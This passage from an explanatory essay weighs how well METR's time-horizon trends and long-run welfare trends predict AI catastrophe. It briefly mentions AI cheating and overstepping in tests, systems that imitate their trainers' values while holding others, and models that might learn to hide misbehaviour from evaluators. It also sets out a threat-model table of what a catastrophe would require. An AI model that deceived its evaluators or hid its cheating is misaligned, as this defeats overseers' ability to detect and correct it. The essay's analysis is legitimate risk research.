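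Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Part of Naam's gap also arises because METR times contractors who are new to a problem, while an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

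A constant gap would only delay the scenarios. A factor of 33 or 41 is a little over five doublings, which would take nearly two years at 131 days each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, just shifting the benchmark curve a couple of years later would not correct it. But five months at one company is a short record, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

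METR has tested AI on one real project, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to reduce it further. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and people had spent very roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. That is a modest result for systems that might soon improve themselves, but it is better than that of the older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which achieved no speedup.

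Even when an AI system has a real ability, that ability takes time to have an effect. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The laboratory trial with 153 novices also gives reason for caution, because models that did well on written virology tests gave no measurable help with the core laboratory tasks.

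### Requirements without a curve

For the scenarios to become feasible, AI systems would have to meet all the requirements of a catastrophe, and researchers have measured progress towards only some of them:

| Requirement | Repeated measurements | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Doing long technical work | Time horizons, simulated cyberattacks, virology tests | How far the results carry over to physical work |
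| Aiming at a catastrophe | Rates of cheating and overstepping in tests | What a system would do if it had real power |
| Gaining access to weapons, laboratories or power stations | None | How often an attempt would succeed |
| Deceiving or persuading enough people | Separate experiments, no long series | Whether the effect would last for months and survive suspicion |
| Running without human maintainers | Yearly counts of robots | Whether robots could repair everything they depend on |
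| Overcoming people's defences | None | How quickly people would notice and respond |

Access depends largely on people's choices. A model that can do a month's work still cannot open a valve in a power station unless someone has connected the valve to a network or the model can get someone to turn it. A government could double the number of such connections in a year or remove them all, regardless of how time horizons changed.

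AI systems' aims are even harder to extrapolate. Grace points out that an AI system's values need not match people's perfectly, since people's own values differ and most people live together safely. The risk depends on how far a system's values are from ours and how much distance is safe, and nobody has measured either. She suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it has learned what human faces look like, which is very well. But she also acknowledges that a system might learn to imitate the values its trainers want while having others.

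Because of that possibility, a record of bad behaviour would be hard to interpret even if researchers had kept one for years. A rising rate of cheating would be worrying, but a falling rate might mean either that models had become more honest or that they had become better at hiding their cheating. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

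Although it is reasonable to expect that AI systems will become able to do more of what the scenarios require, task length also doesn't show when catastrophe becomes feasible. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require people to work together. METR's researcher says nobody knows whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years without help or would need a manager's regular feedback, because none of the tasks involve a conversation with a person.

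### The trend in human welfare

Sceptics can also point to a trend, since the total value of what people consume has tended to rise for about 12,000 years, through plagues, wars and the fall of empires. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) uses this trend to defend the common feeling that talk of AI doom is absurd. Extinction would break one of the longest trends we know of, while clever theories of disaster have a mixed record and AI has so far tended to become more useful to people. The post calls this argument very strong, but considers the case for existential risk at least as strong.

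One problem is that the line is straight only on a graph that plots consumption against the number of years left until 2047. Extending it means consumption grows without limit as 2047 approaches, and the formula has no meaningful value afterwards. A commenter therefore argues that anyone who trusts the line should expect something completely unprecedented within 30 years. Fitting a gentler curve instead would mean choosing the curve to suit the conclusion.

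The trend line may also not measure welfare. Another commenter points out that it counts things made on purpose, so it would continue in a world without people where machines built solar-system-sized factories for one another. Under gradual disempowerment, for example, growth would continue but no longer benefit people.

Bertrand Russell told a story about a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and one day wrings its neck. The chicken remembered its past feedings accurately but did not know why the man fed it. People know much more about why their own welfare has risen. They invented better tools, traded, and repaired what went wrong, and they will go on doing so. This is a good reason for optimism about disasters that leave people able to respond, but a weaker one when the danger is that people might lose control of the tools.

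Other long trends are less reassuring. Almost every species that ever lived has died out, including every human species except ours. But these extinctions were spread over immense periods. The post's author replies that, on this evidence, we should still expect to last at least a thousand more years, and perhaps a million.

### Choosing a trend

Anyone extrapolating a trend must choose what to measure, when to start and what shape of curve to fit, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference class. Freitas-Groff got very different probabilities from the same fossils depending on whether the count covered great apes or all primates. Similarly, projections from METR's doubling times give 19 hours or 93 hours for the same month, depending on whether the series starts in 2019 or 2024. Extrapolating the length of software tasks would lead someone to expect very powerful AI, while extrapolating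 human consumption would lead them to expect people to be richer than ever. Both forecasts may be right for years, because AI can become more powerful while people become richer, until something goes badly wrong.

An extrapolation is more reliable when we know what has driven the trend and have reason to think those causes will continue. Time horizons have risen because companies bought more computing, found better methods and, more recently, used AI in their own research. We can check whether they are still doing so. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, we would have good reason to expect slower progress before any test showed it. People can still disagree about which cause matters most.

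Forecasts of ability can also be tested soon, which is an advantage. If one person expects horizons to double every 89 days and another expects every 196, their forecasts will differ almost fivefold after a year, and METR could tell them who was closer if it had long enough tasks. They could also test wider claims by predicting how much real work AI will do at OpenAI next year, or how many power companies will let it operate their equipment. No comparable test exists for the last step, from what AI can do to the death of everyone, and two people who agreed about every point on the curve so far could still disagree completely about that step.
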